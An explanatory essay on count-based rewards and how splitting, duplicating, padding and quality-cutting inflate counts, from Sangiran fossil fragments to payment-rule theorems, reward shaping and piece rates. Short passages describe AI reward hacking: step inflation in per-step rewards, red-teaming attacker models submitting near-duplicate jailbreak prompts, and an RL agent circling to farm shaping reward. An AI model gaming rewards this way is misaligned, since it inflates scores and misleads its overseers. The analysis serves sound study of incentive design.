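# Count-based rewards and the splitting of work into more scorable units

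## What it means to reward a count

A count-based reward depends on how many things a person or model produces, regardless of their value. Clothing factories have paid per garment, universities per published paper, and software companies per reported security flaw. AI developers now train models with rewards that increase with each successful attack or correct reasoning step. In all these settings, people or models can sometimes get a larger reward by splitting, which means dividing the same work into more units without adding value.

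### The skull from Sangiran

In the 1930s the palaeontologist G. H. R. von Koenigswald relied on villagers around Sangiran, in central Java, to find early human fossils. Hermanto's *Public Perception When Koenigswald in Sangiran* describes how the fossil trade led people who had known the bones as *balung buto*, giants' bones, to treat them as goods with a price. Von Koenigswald paid the collectors wages and bonuses, and taught them how to search, protect what they found, and tell an important fossil from a lesser one.

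In 1937 one of Gustav Heinrich Ralph von Koenigswald's helpers brought him a piece of skull from *Pithecanthropus*, now classed as *Homo erectus*. He wanted the rest and offered to pay for further fossils by the piece. By the usual account, he then discovered that the collectors were breaking large pieces into small ones to have more to sell. Christine Hertler's biographical entry *Von Koenigswald, Gustav Heinrich Ralph* records that the collectors damaged the skull while gathering it, and that he put it together from thirty fragments.

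The broken skull was an important specimen. Linda Hall Library's *Gustav von Koenigswald* (2017) describes it as very similar to the skullcap that Eugène Dubois, a Dutch physician, had found at nearby Trinil in 1891, and as the find that confirmed *Pithecanthropus* as a well-defined species. The physical damage was mostly reversible, since fossil bone with fresh breaks is fairly easy to fit back together. But Dubois measured the thirty fragments in a published photograph, compared them with a picture of the rebuilt skull and concluded that the reconstruction was wrong. He eventually accused von Koenigswald of falsifying it. Blaming the pay scheme for this quarrel would go too far, because Dubois had already disputed a jawbone from the site by measuring photographs.

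There is better evidence that the fossils were broken than that collectors broke them for money. Hertler gives no reason for the damage, and a digging tool can also shatter a fossil. Some versions of the story add that von Koenigswald stopped the payments and that villagers burned their remaining skulls in revenge. This fits poorly with later events, so the burning is best left out. Within two years his collectors had gone back to Sangiran at his request and sent him seven large fragments of another, almost complete cranium, and more jawbones followed. It is still plausible that collectors broke bones because he offered to pay by the piece, which is enough to show how the incentive works.

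### The parts of a count-based reward

Any scheme of this sort has four parts, though the people who set it up often leave one of them unstated.

- The unit is the thing that the payer counts and pays for. At Sangiran it was a piece of fossil skull.
- The unit rule decides what counts as one unit, and when two submissions are the same unit. No record of an explicit rule at Sangiran survives in the usual account. By default, a piece was any bit of bone that had come away from the others.
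- The payment function turns a unit, or a set of units, into a reward. The simplest one is a flat price for each unit.
- The validity check establishes that a unit is what the submitter says it is: here, that the object was fossil human bone and came from neither a pig nor a riverbed.

Some schemes that reward a count fail because the proof they accept does not show that the work was done. In 1902 the colonial government in Hanoi paid one cent for each dead rat and accepted a severed tail as proof. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go.

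Paying for skull fragments by the piece failed for a different reason. Every splinter was a real piece of a real *Pithecanthropus*, so a buyer could have examined each one with perfect skill and accepted them all. Checking units one at a time cannot detect that two pieces were a single piece the day before, so the rule that defines a unit has to deal with this. If fragments that join along a fresh break had counted as one piece, breaking a bone would have earned nothing. Von Koenigswald could have enforced that rule, since he was going to fit the fragments together anyway, but he would have had to hold back part of the payment until he had done so.

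The splitting gain is the extra reward a submitter gets by dividing a fixed piece of work into more units. The filing cost is the effort, money or reputation the submitter gives up to put in one more unit. It was small for a villager who could break a large piece of skull in two with a stone. Splitting is worthwhile for the submitter roughly when the gain is larger than the added filing cost, though the exact condition depends on the payment function.

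A unit's marginal value is how much it adds, for the payer, to the worth of everything already submitted. This can vary enormously between units that look alike, but a payer who offers a flat price per piece pays the same for each. An anatomist may learn more from a fragment that closes the last gap in a brow ridge than from the ten before it. The second half of a freshly broken fragment only restores what the break took away.

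The incentive can also favor merging, which means packing separate results into fewer units. People will do this if each submission requires a day of paperwork, or if the payer caps the number of submissions per person. Merging can hide things that the payer would have wanted to see separately. A payer who prevents splitting by making every submission laborious should expect some merging.

### Four ways to raise a count

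Splitting is one of four ways to raise a count without adding value. Distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

Splitting divides the same content into smaller units. Putting the units back together would restore the original work, perhaps with slight damage.

Duplicating means submitting the same unit twice to collect two rewards. The second copy usually looks different from the first. It may describe the same software flaw in new words, or the same experiment under a new title. The unit rule already forbids this, and the submitter relies on nobody noticing the match. The natural defence is therefore to get better at detecting duplicates. That would not have helped at Sangiran, where no two splinters were copies of each other.

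Padding is the addition of units that are trivial or repeated but valid under the rules, which distinguishes it from duplicating. In 2020, Hacktoberfest, a yearly event that encourages people to contribute to open-source software, offered a free T-shirt to the first 75,000 participants who submitted at least four pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Volunteer maintainers had to deal with a wave of frivolous pull requests. A fifth pull request earned nothing, which limited what any one person could gain but not how many people would submit four trivial edits to get a shirt. In 2025, Amazon introduced a leaderboard of how heavily its software developers used AI tools, and employees reported that colleagues ran pointless tasks through an AI agent to climb it.

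The last way is to lower the quality of each unit, putting in as little work as the validity check allows and using the time saved to make more. Gun buyback programmes in the United States, which pay a flat rate for each firearm handed in, have received batches of crude 3D-printed parts that just met the legal definition of a firearm. These parts did not come from splitting better guns, so a rule against splitting would not have applied. The programmes needed a stricter check or a price that depended on what was handed in.

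Real cases mix these responses. A researcher who divides one study into four papers will probably repeat the description of the methods in each, and may write all four in a hurry. It still helps to ask which response has the largest effect before changing the rules.

The phrase "without adding value" is the harder problem, because splitting work is often useful. Two short bug reports can go to two different programmers, and a proof written in many small steps is easier to check than one that skips steps. Someone who files five units where another person would have filed one has therefore not necessarily gamed the count. It depends on what the payer can do with the five units that they could not have done with the one. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that, which is why disputes over splitting so often become disputes over the unit rule.

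A related but separate failure occurs when a bounty leads people to create more of the problem it was meant to reduce. In the best-known story, people in Delhi under British rule bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones. The story is probably false, since no record from the period documents any such breeding. A bred cobra would be a new, complete unit rather than a fragment or a copy. The payer's mistake is to pay for dead snakes when the aim is fewer living ones, and no rule about what counts as a unit would correct it.

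### Why people pay by count anyway

Given all this, paying for value directly looks like the obvious answer. Sangiran shows why people seldom do it.

When a villager handed over a fragment, neither side knew what it was worth. Von Koenigswald and Dubois argued in print for years over what the Javanese fossils were. According to Linda Hall Library, von Koenigswald and the anatomist Franz Weidenreich agreed that the Javanese and "Peking Man" fossils belonged to one species only in 1939, when von Koenigswald took his specimens to China and they could be compared side by side. The fossils were renamed *Homo erectus* even later. A collector could hardly have waited that long to be paid. Much of the work that people now reward by count is also of unknown worth when the reward is given. A scientific paper's worth may become clear only after decades, and the worth of repairing a security flaw is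 the harm from the attack it prevented, which nobody observes.

A count is available the same day and takes almost no effort. It also makes collectors easy to compare, because forty pieces are more than thirty no matter who collected them. Ranking collectors by the scientific importance of their finds would require an expert, and people would dispute the result.

Trust matters too, and it may matter most to the seller. A buyer who pays by value and also judges that value gains by judging low, and a seller who knows little about palaeontology cannot prove the judgement wrong. Both sides can check a count, so it protects the weaker party in a way that a more accurate measure might not. Replacing the count with expert judgement removes some of that protection.

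The offer at Sangiran to pay by the piece also made sense in itself. A skull that has lain in the ground for hundreds of thousands of years may already be in fragments, and collectors who expect money only for impressive specimens have little reason to pick up the small ones. Payment by the piece gives them a reason, but they earn the same for a fragment they made by breaking a larger piece as for one they found.

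### Rewards for machines, bug bounties and red-teaming

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its behaviour. The program produces some behaviour, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and a scoring procedure assigns it a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The designers' purpose affects training only through the score, so if some behaviour scores well without serving that purpose, training still makes it more frequent.

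The program is then reward hacking, which means it raises the measured reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. All four ways of inflating a count can be reward hacking. The problem is worse in one way than in the fossil trade, where a villager had to notice that two small pieces sold for more than one large piece. Training can inflate a count without any person or program noticing that this raises the reward. Suppose the reward gives a point for each correct step in an answer, and some answers take twelve steps to make an argument that others make in six. The longer answers score higher, so training makes them more common. This kind of step inflation is a known risk for language models whose training scores every step.

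Bug bounties apply count-based pay to computer security. A company or public body offers money to outsiders who find security flaws in its software and report them privately, so that it can fix the flaws before criminals use them. Most programmes pay for each valid report, and more for dangerous flaws. One programming mistake can cause failures in a dozen places, and the unit rule determines whether that counts as one flaw or twelve. AI systems now search for such flaws too, and the people who build and compare these systems need to count what each one finds.

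Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. With a language model, testers look for prompts that lead it to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Doing this by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use a second AI model as the attacker and reward it for each successful prompt. Two prompts that differ by a single word may both succeed. If each earns the full reward, the attacking model can raise its total by making small changes to one successful prompt, while the developers learn about only one weakness.

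Count-based rewards differ from count-based exploration, a reinforcement learning technique for programs that settle too early on the first tolerable strategy and never try the alternatives. In count-based exploration, the designer adds a bonus for reaching situations, or "states", that the program has rarely visited. A common version sets the bonus at β/√*N*(*s*), where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits so far to state *s* and β is a constant that fixes the size of the bonus. With β at 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns one half and the hundredth earns one tenth. This bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, whereas a count-based reward grows with the counted output.

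## When splitting pays: the arithmetic of payment rules

### The splitting condition

A collector at Sangiran with one large piece of skull could sell it whole or in pieces. More generally, suppose the payer can measure a unit's worth, *v*. The submitter receives *f*(*v*) for the unit, where *f* is the payment function, and pays a filing cost *c*. Filing the work whole leaves the submitter with *f*(*v*) − *c*.

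Now let the submitter cut the same work into two parts worth *a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* = *v*. The two units bring in *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) and cost 2*c* to file. Splitting therefore pays when

*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) − *c* > *f*(*v*).

Splitting a result into *n* parts requires *n* − 1 extra filings, so it pays only if the payments for the parts together exceed *f*(*v*) by more than (*n* − 1)*c*. When the inequality is reversed, someone with two separate results worth *a* and *b* does better to merge them.

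Suppose a result is worth 10 points, and the payer offers a flat $500 for any report worth at least 2 points. Each report costs $50 to file. Submitted as one report, the result earns $450. Split into five reports of 2 points each, it earns 5 × ($500 − $50) = $2,250. The submitter stops at five only because six equal reports would each fall below the 2-point threshold.

Raising the filing cost is a poor defence against splitting. Each extra report earns $500 minus the filing cost, so splitting stays profitable until filing costs the full $500, and by then nobody has a reason to file a good report either. A higher threshold does stop splitting, but it also leaves small results unpaid. It encourages merging too, because two unrelated results worth 1 point each would earn $500 if combined in one report but nothing if filed separately.

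If the payer instead offers $100 per point, the single report yields $1,000 − $50 = $950, and the five reports yield 5 × ($200 − $50) = $750. The submitter is paid $1,000 either way, but splitting adds $200 in filing costs for the four extra reports.

A price list can also rise too steeply. If a report pays $10 times the square of its worth in points, a 10-point report still earns $1,000, but a 2-point report earns only $40, less than it costs to file. Nobody would split work under this rule, but a submitter with two unrelated 5-point results would earn $250 for each if they were filed separately and $1,000 for both in one report.

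| Payment function | One report worth 10 points | Five reports worth 2 points each |
|---|---|---|
| $500 flat, from 2 points up | $450 | $2,250 |
| $100 per point | $950 | $750 |
| $10 × points squared | $950 | −$50 |

(All amounts are after filing costs.)

The shape of the payment function explains the pattern. If a worthless unit earns nothing and each further point earns less than the one before, splitting pays because more of the points are early ones, which earn the most. If each further point earns more than the last, the submitter does better to put as many points as possible in one unit. The flat fee combines the two shapes, since it jumps at the threshold and stays constant after that.

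### Why only proportional pay resists both

Set the filing cost to zero for a moment. A payment function is immune to splitting if *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) is never more than *f*(*a* + *b*), and immune to merging if it is never less. To be immune to both, it has to satisfy

*f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)

for every *a* and *b*. This is Cauchy's equation. Pay in proportion to worth, *f*(*v*) = *kv*, plainly satisfies it. Nothing else does, provided that a more valuable unit never earns less than a less valuable one.

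To prove this, let *k* be the payment for a unit worth 1 point. Cutting that unit into *n* equal parts must leave the total payment unchanged, so each part earns *k*/*n*. Joining *m* such parts makes a unit worth *m*/*n*, which must earn *km*/*n*, so the payment is fixed for every fraction. A worth that is not a fraction, such as √2, has fractions arbitrarily close to it on both sides. Since payments never fall as worth rises, the payment for √2 must lie between the payments for the fractions below and above it, and *k*√2 is the only amount that does so for all of them.

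The last step relies on payments never falling. Without that condition, Cauchy's equation has other solutions, which Georg Hamel constructed in 1905. Their graphs pass arbitrarily close to every point of the plane, so no payer would want to use one as a payment rule.

Once the filing cost is included, proportional pay, *f*(*v*) = *kv*, leaves a small incentive to merge, because merging two results always saves one filing cost. To remove that incentive exactly, the payer would have to refund the cost and pay *kv* + *c*. But filing costs differ between people and the payer can't see them, so anyone whose real cost is below the refund could earn the difference on every empty report. It is probably better to accept a little merging.

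The same problem occurs in practice with the pricing of AI-generated text. Companies that run large language models charge by the token, which may be a whole word or part of one, and the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider bills for four. The customer cannot check the count because they see only the text.

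They proved that if the bill is a sum of prices for individual tokens, the provider has an incentive to misreport unless each token's price is the sum of fixed prices for its characters. The simplest such rule charges the same price for every character, so splitting the text differently doesn't change the bill. But the provider's computing cost depends on the number of tokens, so its profit margin would vary from one answer to the next.

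Artola Velasco and colleagues also tested auditing, the obvious alternative. They imagined a provider that discloses the model's probabilities for each token, so that customers can challenge an implausible division of the text into tokens. Finding the longest plausible division is computationally intractable in general, but a simple procedure that splits tokens one at a time and then checks the result still overcharged customers. On a small Llama model, the overcharge was up to 11.2% under the loosest of three plausibility settings and 0.28% under the strictest, so disclosure greatly reduced the gain from splitting but did not eliminate it. The theorem on prices covers only different reports of the same text, though, and a provider that charges per character still earns more from a wordier answer.

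### Overlapping results and the telescoping sum

So far the worths of the parts have added up to the worth of the whole, but often they don't. Suppose two reports are worth 6 points each alone but only 10 together, because 2 points' worth of material appears in both. At $100 per point of stand-alone worth, the pair earns $1,200, while the same material in one report would earn $1,000. Proportional pay rewards splitting in this case because it pays twice for the repeated material.

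The payer can repair this by paying each unit its marginal value. Let *W*₁ be the worth of the first unit, *W*₂ the worth of the first two taken together, and so on up to *W*ₙ, with *W*₀ = 0 for an empty set. The *i*-th unit earns *k*(*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁). Leaving out the constant *k*, the payments add up to

(*W*₁ − *W*₀) + (*W*₂ − *W*₁) + … + (*W*ₙ − *W*ₙ₋₁) = *W*ₙ − *W*₀ = *W*ₙ.

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. The total depends only on the worth of everything submitted, however the submitter divided it. In the example, the first report earns $600 and the second $400. Exact duplicates and padding that adds nothing to the set earn nothing.

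This protection requires the payer to compare each new unit with everything already submitted, which takes far more work than judging the unit alone. When there are several submitters, whoever files first gets paid for the material they share, so people have a reason to rush. If two halves of a result are useless apart, the person who files the first half earns nothing and whoever files the second half gets the full amount. The total payment is the same in every case, but a submitter may still gain or lose by splitting work if rivals can file between the parts.

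Prediction markets use the same cancellation. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes market scoring rules, a design by the economist Robin Hanson in which participants take turns revising a shared forecast. Each participant in effect collects the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the one it replaces, so the organiser pays only for the final forecast. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability of the outcome that later occurs from *p* to *p*′ receives *b* log(*p*′/*p*), where *b* sets the size of the stakes. Moving it from 0.2 to 0.8 in one trade earns *b* log 4. Moving it from 0.2 to 0.4 and then from 0.4 to 0.8 earns *b* log 2 each time, which adds up to the same amount.

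*An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) states this property as an axiom called path independence, under which a participant cannot gain more from several trades in a row than from the single best trade. The markets that satisfy both this axiom and the requirement that traders do best by revealing their true beliefs are exactly those built on scoring rules. As with reports, the axiom does not cover trades with someone else's in between.

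A trader may also try to profit by posing as several traders under false names. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) presents a market scoring rule for traders with limited budgets in which dividing one trade among successive identities brings no extra profit. It requires traders to deposit their budgets in advance so that they can't overstate them.

### Potential-based reward shaping

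In reinforcement learning, a program rewarded only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find that reward. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can go wrong in much the same way as paying per piece.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates this with a bicycle on a short track. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point. With no time limit, riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

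This has happened in a real experiment. Klassen quotes a 1998 account by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a learning program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a football-playing robot. If the robot is also rewarded for getting the ball, the rewards for touching it can add up to more than those for scoring goals.

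Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be an estimate of progress so far. For a move from state *s* to state *s*′ the program then receives the extra reward

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. When γ is 1, the extra reward equals the change in potential. On Klassen's track, a step forward now adds 3 points and a step back subtracts 3, so riding back and forth earns no net bonus and still loses 1 point per move.

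The extra rewards telescope over a run of *T* steps, just as marginal payments do. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by γ^*t*, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total is γ^*T*Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state and *s*_*T* the last one. If the potential is zero in the final state, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). The program cannot change where it started, so every course of action gets the same total bonus, and the bonus doesn't change which one is best. Without discounting, this requires every run to reach a final state eventually, which Klassen states as an assumption.

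Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form, other than a rescaling of the original rewards, can make an inferior course of action optimal in some task. A bonus per completed subgoal might still be harmless in a particular setting, but the designer would have to show why, using further knowledge of the task.

Marginal pay and potential-based shaping use the same subtraction for different purposes. Marginal pay is the submitter's whole reward, and its total should equal the value of the work. A shaping reward is added to the true reward, and its total should be the same whatever the program does, so that only the true reward determines which course of action is best.

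A count can safely serve as a potential. In one experiment that Klassen describes, a program had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, which made five subgoals. The potential was −((5 − *n* − 0.5)/5)*t*, where *n* is the number of subgoals already achieved and *t* is a fixed estimate of the steps the whole task needs. Each flag raises the potential by *t*/5. The program gets a signal every time the count goes up, but the signal's total does not depend on the program's route.

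More recent work on language models describes limits to this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action scores best, even though the program cannot collect it twice. It adds that bonuses repeated at every step are worse because they can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes shaping token-by-token training with a potential based on a model of output length, but says the potential must stay fixed during training. If the designer updates it while the program learns, the terms that should cancel come from different versions of Φ and the standard guarantee no longer applies.

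Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason why the method is harmless. For several common algorithms, a program that receives these rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potentials built into its initial estimates. The shaping reward therefore gives the learner a head start without changing its goal.

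### Dividing a fixed sum

The payer in these examples can spend more when more good work arrives. Many payers instead divide a fixed sum, as some bug bounty contests do when several people report the same flaw. Each person's payment then depends on everyone else's claims, so the proof from Cauchy's equation does not apply directly.

Economists have studied this problem in bankruptcy, where a firm owes its creditors more than it has left. A creditor might split one claim among several subsidiaries, or several creditors might merge their claims into one. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proved that dividing the money in proportion to the claims is the only rule immune to both manipulations for all possible claims.

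One of her examples uses a rule that game theorists derived from the Talmud. When the money covers less than half of the total claims, everyone receives an equal amount, except that nobody gets more than half of their own claim. With $400 to divide among claims of $100, $200, $300 and $400, the largest creditor receives $125. If that creditor splits into two, each owed $200, the two together receive $175. When the money covers more than half of the total claims, everyone loses an equal amount, except that nobody loses more than half of their own claim, and creditors can gain by merging instead. With $700 to divide, the two smallest creditors receive about $167 between them if they stay separate and $200 if they merge.

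de Frutos also found that the shape of the rule matters here just as it does for a payment function. Her result covers rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally, and give the same answer when a subgroup divides its own share again. Among these, the rules immune to splitting are those under which a creditor's award curves upwards as the claim grows, and the rules immune to merging are those under which it curves downwards. Paying everyone the same amount up to the size of their claim belongs to the downward-curving kind, so it invites splitting much as a flat fee does. A rule that pays anything at all for a claim of zero is open to manipulation too, since a creditor can add any number of empty claims.

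Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, derived the proportional rule from weaker assumptions. Ruling out gains from splits and mergers involving two claimants at a time is enough, provided that the rule pays out the whole sum, there are at least three potential claimants, and awards meet a mild boundedness condition. Their proof also uses Cauchy's equation. They allow claims with several dimensions, which is useful when work is scored on more than one criterion. If awards are never negative, the payer can divide a separate part of the money in proportion to each criterion. The size of each part may depend on the total claims and the sum available, but not on how the claimants have divided those totals among themselves.

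Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, weakened the requirement again by applying it only to splits into identical claims and mergers of identical claims. The weaker requirement still leads to the proportional rule when combined with either continuity or the condition that a larger claim never earns less. The short proof above also cut units only into equal parts. A payer therefore cannot make a curved price list safe by forbidding unequal splits.

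Blockchains raise the question in terms of false identities. In Bitcoin, computer operators called miners compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and collects a reward. A miner can open any number of accounts and divide its computing power among them. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which ways of allocating the reward make this pointless. They proved that the proportional rule, under which a miner's expected reward equals its share of the total guessing rate, is the only one with all of the following properties:

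- It ignores miners' names and depends only on their guessing rates.
- It always pays out the whole reward.
- No miner gains by dividing its power among several accounts.
- No group of miners can all gain by combining their power and sharing the proceeds in proportion to it.

One of their alternative rules rewards splitting, and another rewards merging. Suppose two miners each have a guessing rate of 4. If shares are proportional to the square roots of the rates, each expects half the reward, but a miner who splits into four accounts with a rate of 1 each expects two thirds. If shares are proportional to the squares, the same split cuts the miner's expected share from a half to a fifth. The squares rule encourages merging instead. Two miners with a rate of 2 each, competing against a miner with a rate of 4, together expect a third of the reward if they stay separate and half if they combine.

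The uniqueness result assumes that miners care only about their average reward, but most people also dislike risk. Chen and colleagues proved that when miners are risk-averse, no rule that gives the whole reward to at most one randomly chosen miner can deter both false accounts and mergers, provided the rule treats miners alike and sometimes pays out. Two equal miners who merge each get paid about twice as often but half as much each time, which risk-averse people prefer. Bitcoin miners do join large pools, which fits the theorem. The proportional rule becomes immune to both problems again if it gives each miner a guaranteed fraction of every reward instead of a chance at all of it.

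These theorems assume that the size of each claim is known, that dividing a claim loses nothing, and that creating a new identity or an extra claim takes no effort or money. A payer should check these assumptions before relying on the theorems. Splitting reports usually does take some effort or money, which helps the payer, but it is much harder to know what each report is worth.

### What breaks the linear rule in practice

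Adding a minimum payment is the simplest way to spoil a proportional rule. Suppose the payer keeps the rate of $100 per point but promises at least $300 for any valid report, perhaps to encourage beginners. The 10-point result still yields $950 as one report, but as ten 1-point reports it yields 10 × ($300 − $50) = $2,500. Splitting off a small piece pays whenever the minimum exceeds the filing cost plus what the piece would have earned inside the larger report. A minimum no greater than the filing cost therefore doesn't reward splitting, but it probably won't encourage many beginners.

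Rounding up has a similar effect. If the payer rounds each report up to a whole number of points, eight reports worth 1.25 points each count as 2 points each and earn $1,600 in total, or $1,200 after filing costs. Each extra report can gain the submitter at most one rounding step, so the payer can prevent any gain from splitting by keeping the value of a step no higher than the filing cost, which here means rounding to half a point or less. Rounding down encourages merging, because two reports worth 0.9 points each earn nothing separately but $100 when merged. Rounding has a larger effect when there is a fixed sum to divide. Ju and colleagues note that no rule meets their conditions if all awards must be whole numbers.

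If the payer's estimates of worth are noisy but the errors average out to zero, and payments can go negative, the average payment is still proportional to worth and splitting still gains nothing on average. But payers rarely charge people for bad reports. When payments can't fall below zero, errors in the submitter's favour raise the payment in full, while many errors against the submitter lower it only partly or not at all.

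Suppose the payer's estimate of each report's worth has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A worthless report then gets a positive estimate half the time and earns about $80 on average, $30 more than it costs to file. After filing costs, the 10-point result yields about $950 as one report and about $830 as five, so moderate splitting doesn't pay. But splitting it into fifty reports worth 0.2 points each yields about $2,000.

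A grader who hesitates to give any valid report less than 2 points out of 10 does similar damage, because the habit creates an unintended minimum payment. More careful grading would help in both cases, as would applying the floor at zero only once, to the sum of a submitter's estimates. The fifty scraps would then bring in about $1,200 on average and cost $2,500 to file.

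## Piece-rate pay and what happens when the unit changes

Economists have studied how piece-rate pay affects the amount of work people do and, less often, its quality. The best of these studies come from workplaces where it is nearly impossible to split one unit of work into several. A clockmaker, for example, can't submit half a clock as a whole one. Authors, dentists and patent applicants have more control over where one unit ends and the next begins.

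### Windshields at Safelite

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates. They earned about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted, and were guaranteed roughly $11 an hour if their piece-rate earnings for the week came to less. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), the economist Edward Lazear studied the company's records on 3,707 installers over 19 months. Safelite made the change gradually, so he could observe most installers under both systems.

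After adjusting for seasonal and yearly changes in demand, Lazear found that output per installer rose by about 36%. When he compared installers only with their own earlier records, the gain was about 20%, and he attributed this part, a little over half of the total, to incentives. Much of the rest came from selection. Fast installers had the most to gain from piece rates because an hourly wage paid them the same as slow ones, so they became less likely to leave than the slow ones.

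The published version of the paper, Lazear (2000), puts the total gain at 44%. Most of the difference from the 1996 figure probably comes from how the gain is expressed. The 1996 figure is a regression coefficient of 0.36 on the logarithm of output, which corresponds to a rise of about 43%.

The effect was larger after a year than at the start, though some of that growth may reflect slow installers leaving. A given installer's pay rose by nearly 10%, about half the percentage increase in his output, and the company's labour cost per piece of glass fell from about $44 to $35.

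Piece rates give installers a reason to hurry, and a badly fitted windshield can break. Safelite therefore made the installer responsible redo the job on his own time and pay for the replacement glass before he got any more paid work. It also had a system in which a randomly chosen colleague from the same shop did the repair unpaid. Colleagues knew whose mistake they were correcting and pressured anyone who caused too many repairs. Lazear describes these rules but gives no figures on defects, so his study is much better evidence about quantity than about quality. He also warns that Safelite was unusually well suited to piece rates, because output was easy to count and faults were easy to trace.

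The installers had almost no control over the unit, because a job began when a customer telephoned about broken glass, and a manager assigned it. If installers had chosen their own jobs, the price list would have led them to avoid windshields. A sample pay worksheet in a business-school case by Hall, Lazear and Madigan (2000), *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, lists $20 for a windshield and $19 for a side or rear window, although the trade's scale of difficulty rated windshields at 3.4 and other glass at 1.5.

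### When the payer can count only part of the job

Safelite could charge installers for bad work because the faults soon showed and the company knew who had caused them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what an employer should do without that advantage. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, or several aspects of one task, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Paying for what is easy to measure makes people work harder at it, but also draws their attention away from the rest.

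Suppose a worker assembles clocks for eight hours a day. She needs six minutes to build a clock, or eight minutes if she also tests it and corrects any fault, so she can finish 80 untested clocks or 60 tested ones a day. Of the untested clocks, 30% fail after sale. Each working clock brings the factory $5 before wages, and each failure costs it $5. The tested clocks are worth $300 a day to the factory, and the untested ones $160.

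The factory counts clocks and cannot tell who made a faulty one. At $1 per clock, the worker earns $80 a day if she skips the tests and $60 if she does them. Suppose she would give up $10 a day to avoid sending out bad clocks. She will still skip the tests, because they cost her $20. If the factory cuts the rate to 40 cents and makes up her income with a fixed wage, testing costs her only $8, so she does it. At the lower rate, the factory gets fewer clocks but makes more profit.

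Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that the harder it is to measure a worker's other tasks, the weaker the incentive should be on the task the employer can measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the employer can measure output well and the worker would respond strongly to being paid for it. This depends on people willingly doing some unrewarded work, as the clock assembler does. If she didn't mind sending out bad clocks, even a very low piece rate would lead her to skip the tests.

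There is some evidence that fixed pay can be more profitable than piece rates. Lazear and Shaw (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, cite a study by Richard Freeman and Morris Kleiner of a switch from piece rates to salaries. Productivity fell, but profits rose because the piece rates had worked against other aims, such as keeping inventories low.

If the factory can trace failures, it can do better by keeping the $1 rate and refusing to pay for clocks that fail. The worker then earns $60 if she does the tests and $56 if she skips them, so she tests. Safelite's rule on faulty work has the same effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the measurable tasks in one job and the others in another. The factory could pay one person for each clock assembled and another by the hour to test.

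The economist George Baker studied a related problem, in which the measure is a poor guide to where effort is useful. Suppose the factory makes two kinds of clock, and customers have ordered only the one that takes longer to build. An assembler who earns the same for either will build the quicker one. The count of clocks will be accurate, but her choice raises it without raising the factory's income. In Baker's model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom summarise it, workers misallocate their effort in this way between different circumstances, and employers do better with weaker incentives than standard theory suggests. Breaking a fossil to sell more pieces is an extreme case of the same distortion.

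### A secret inspection in five Chinese factories

Testing the multitask model requires measuring quality when workers believe that nobody is checking it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this in five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers packed or finished clocks, alarms and satellite navigation devices, or did simple work on clock parts. Their employers recorded how much each worker produced but inspected no more than 5% of the items, and did not record who had made the inspected items.

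Each session normally lasted three days. On the first day, the researchers recorded normal output. Half the workers then received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% higher than normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day, the two groups swapped. The workers did not know they were in an experiment, or that hired inspectors were checking everything they made, in a separate room or after hours.

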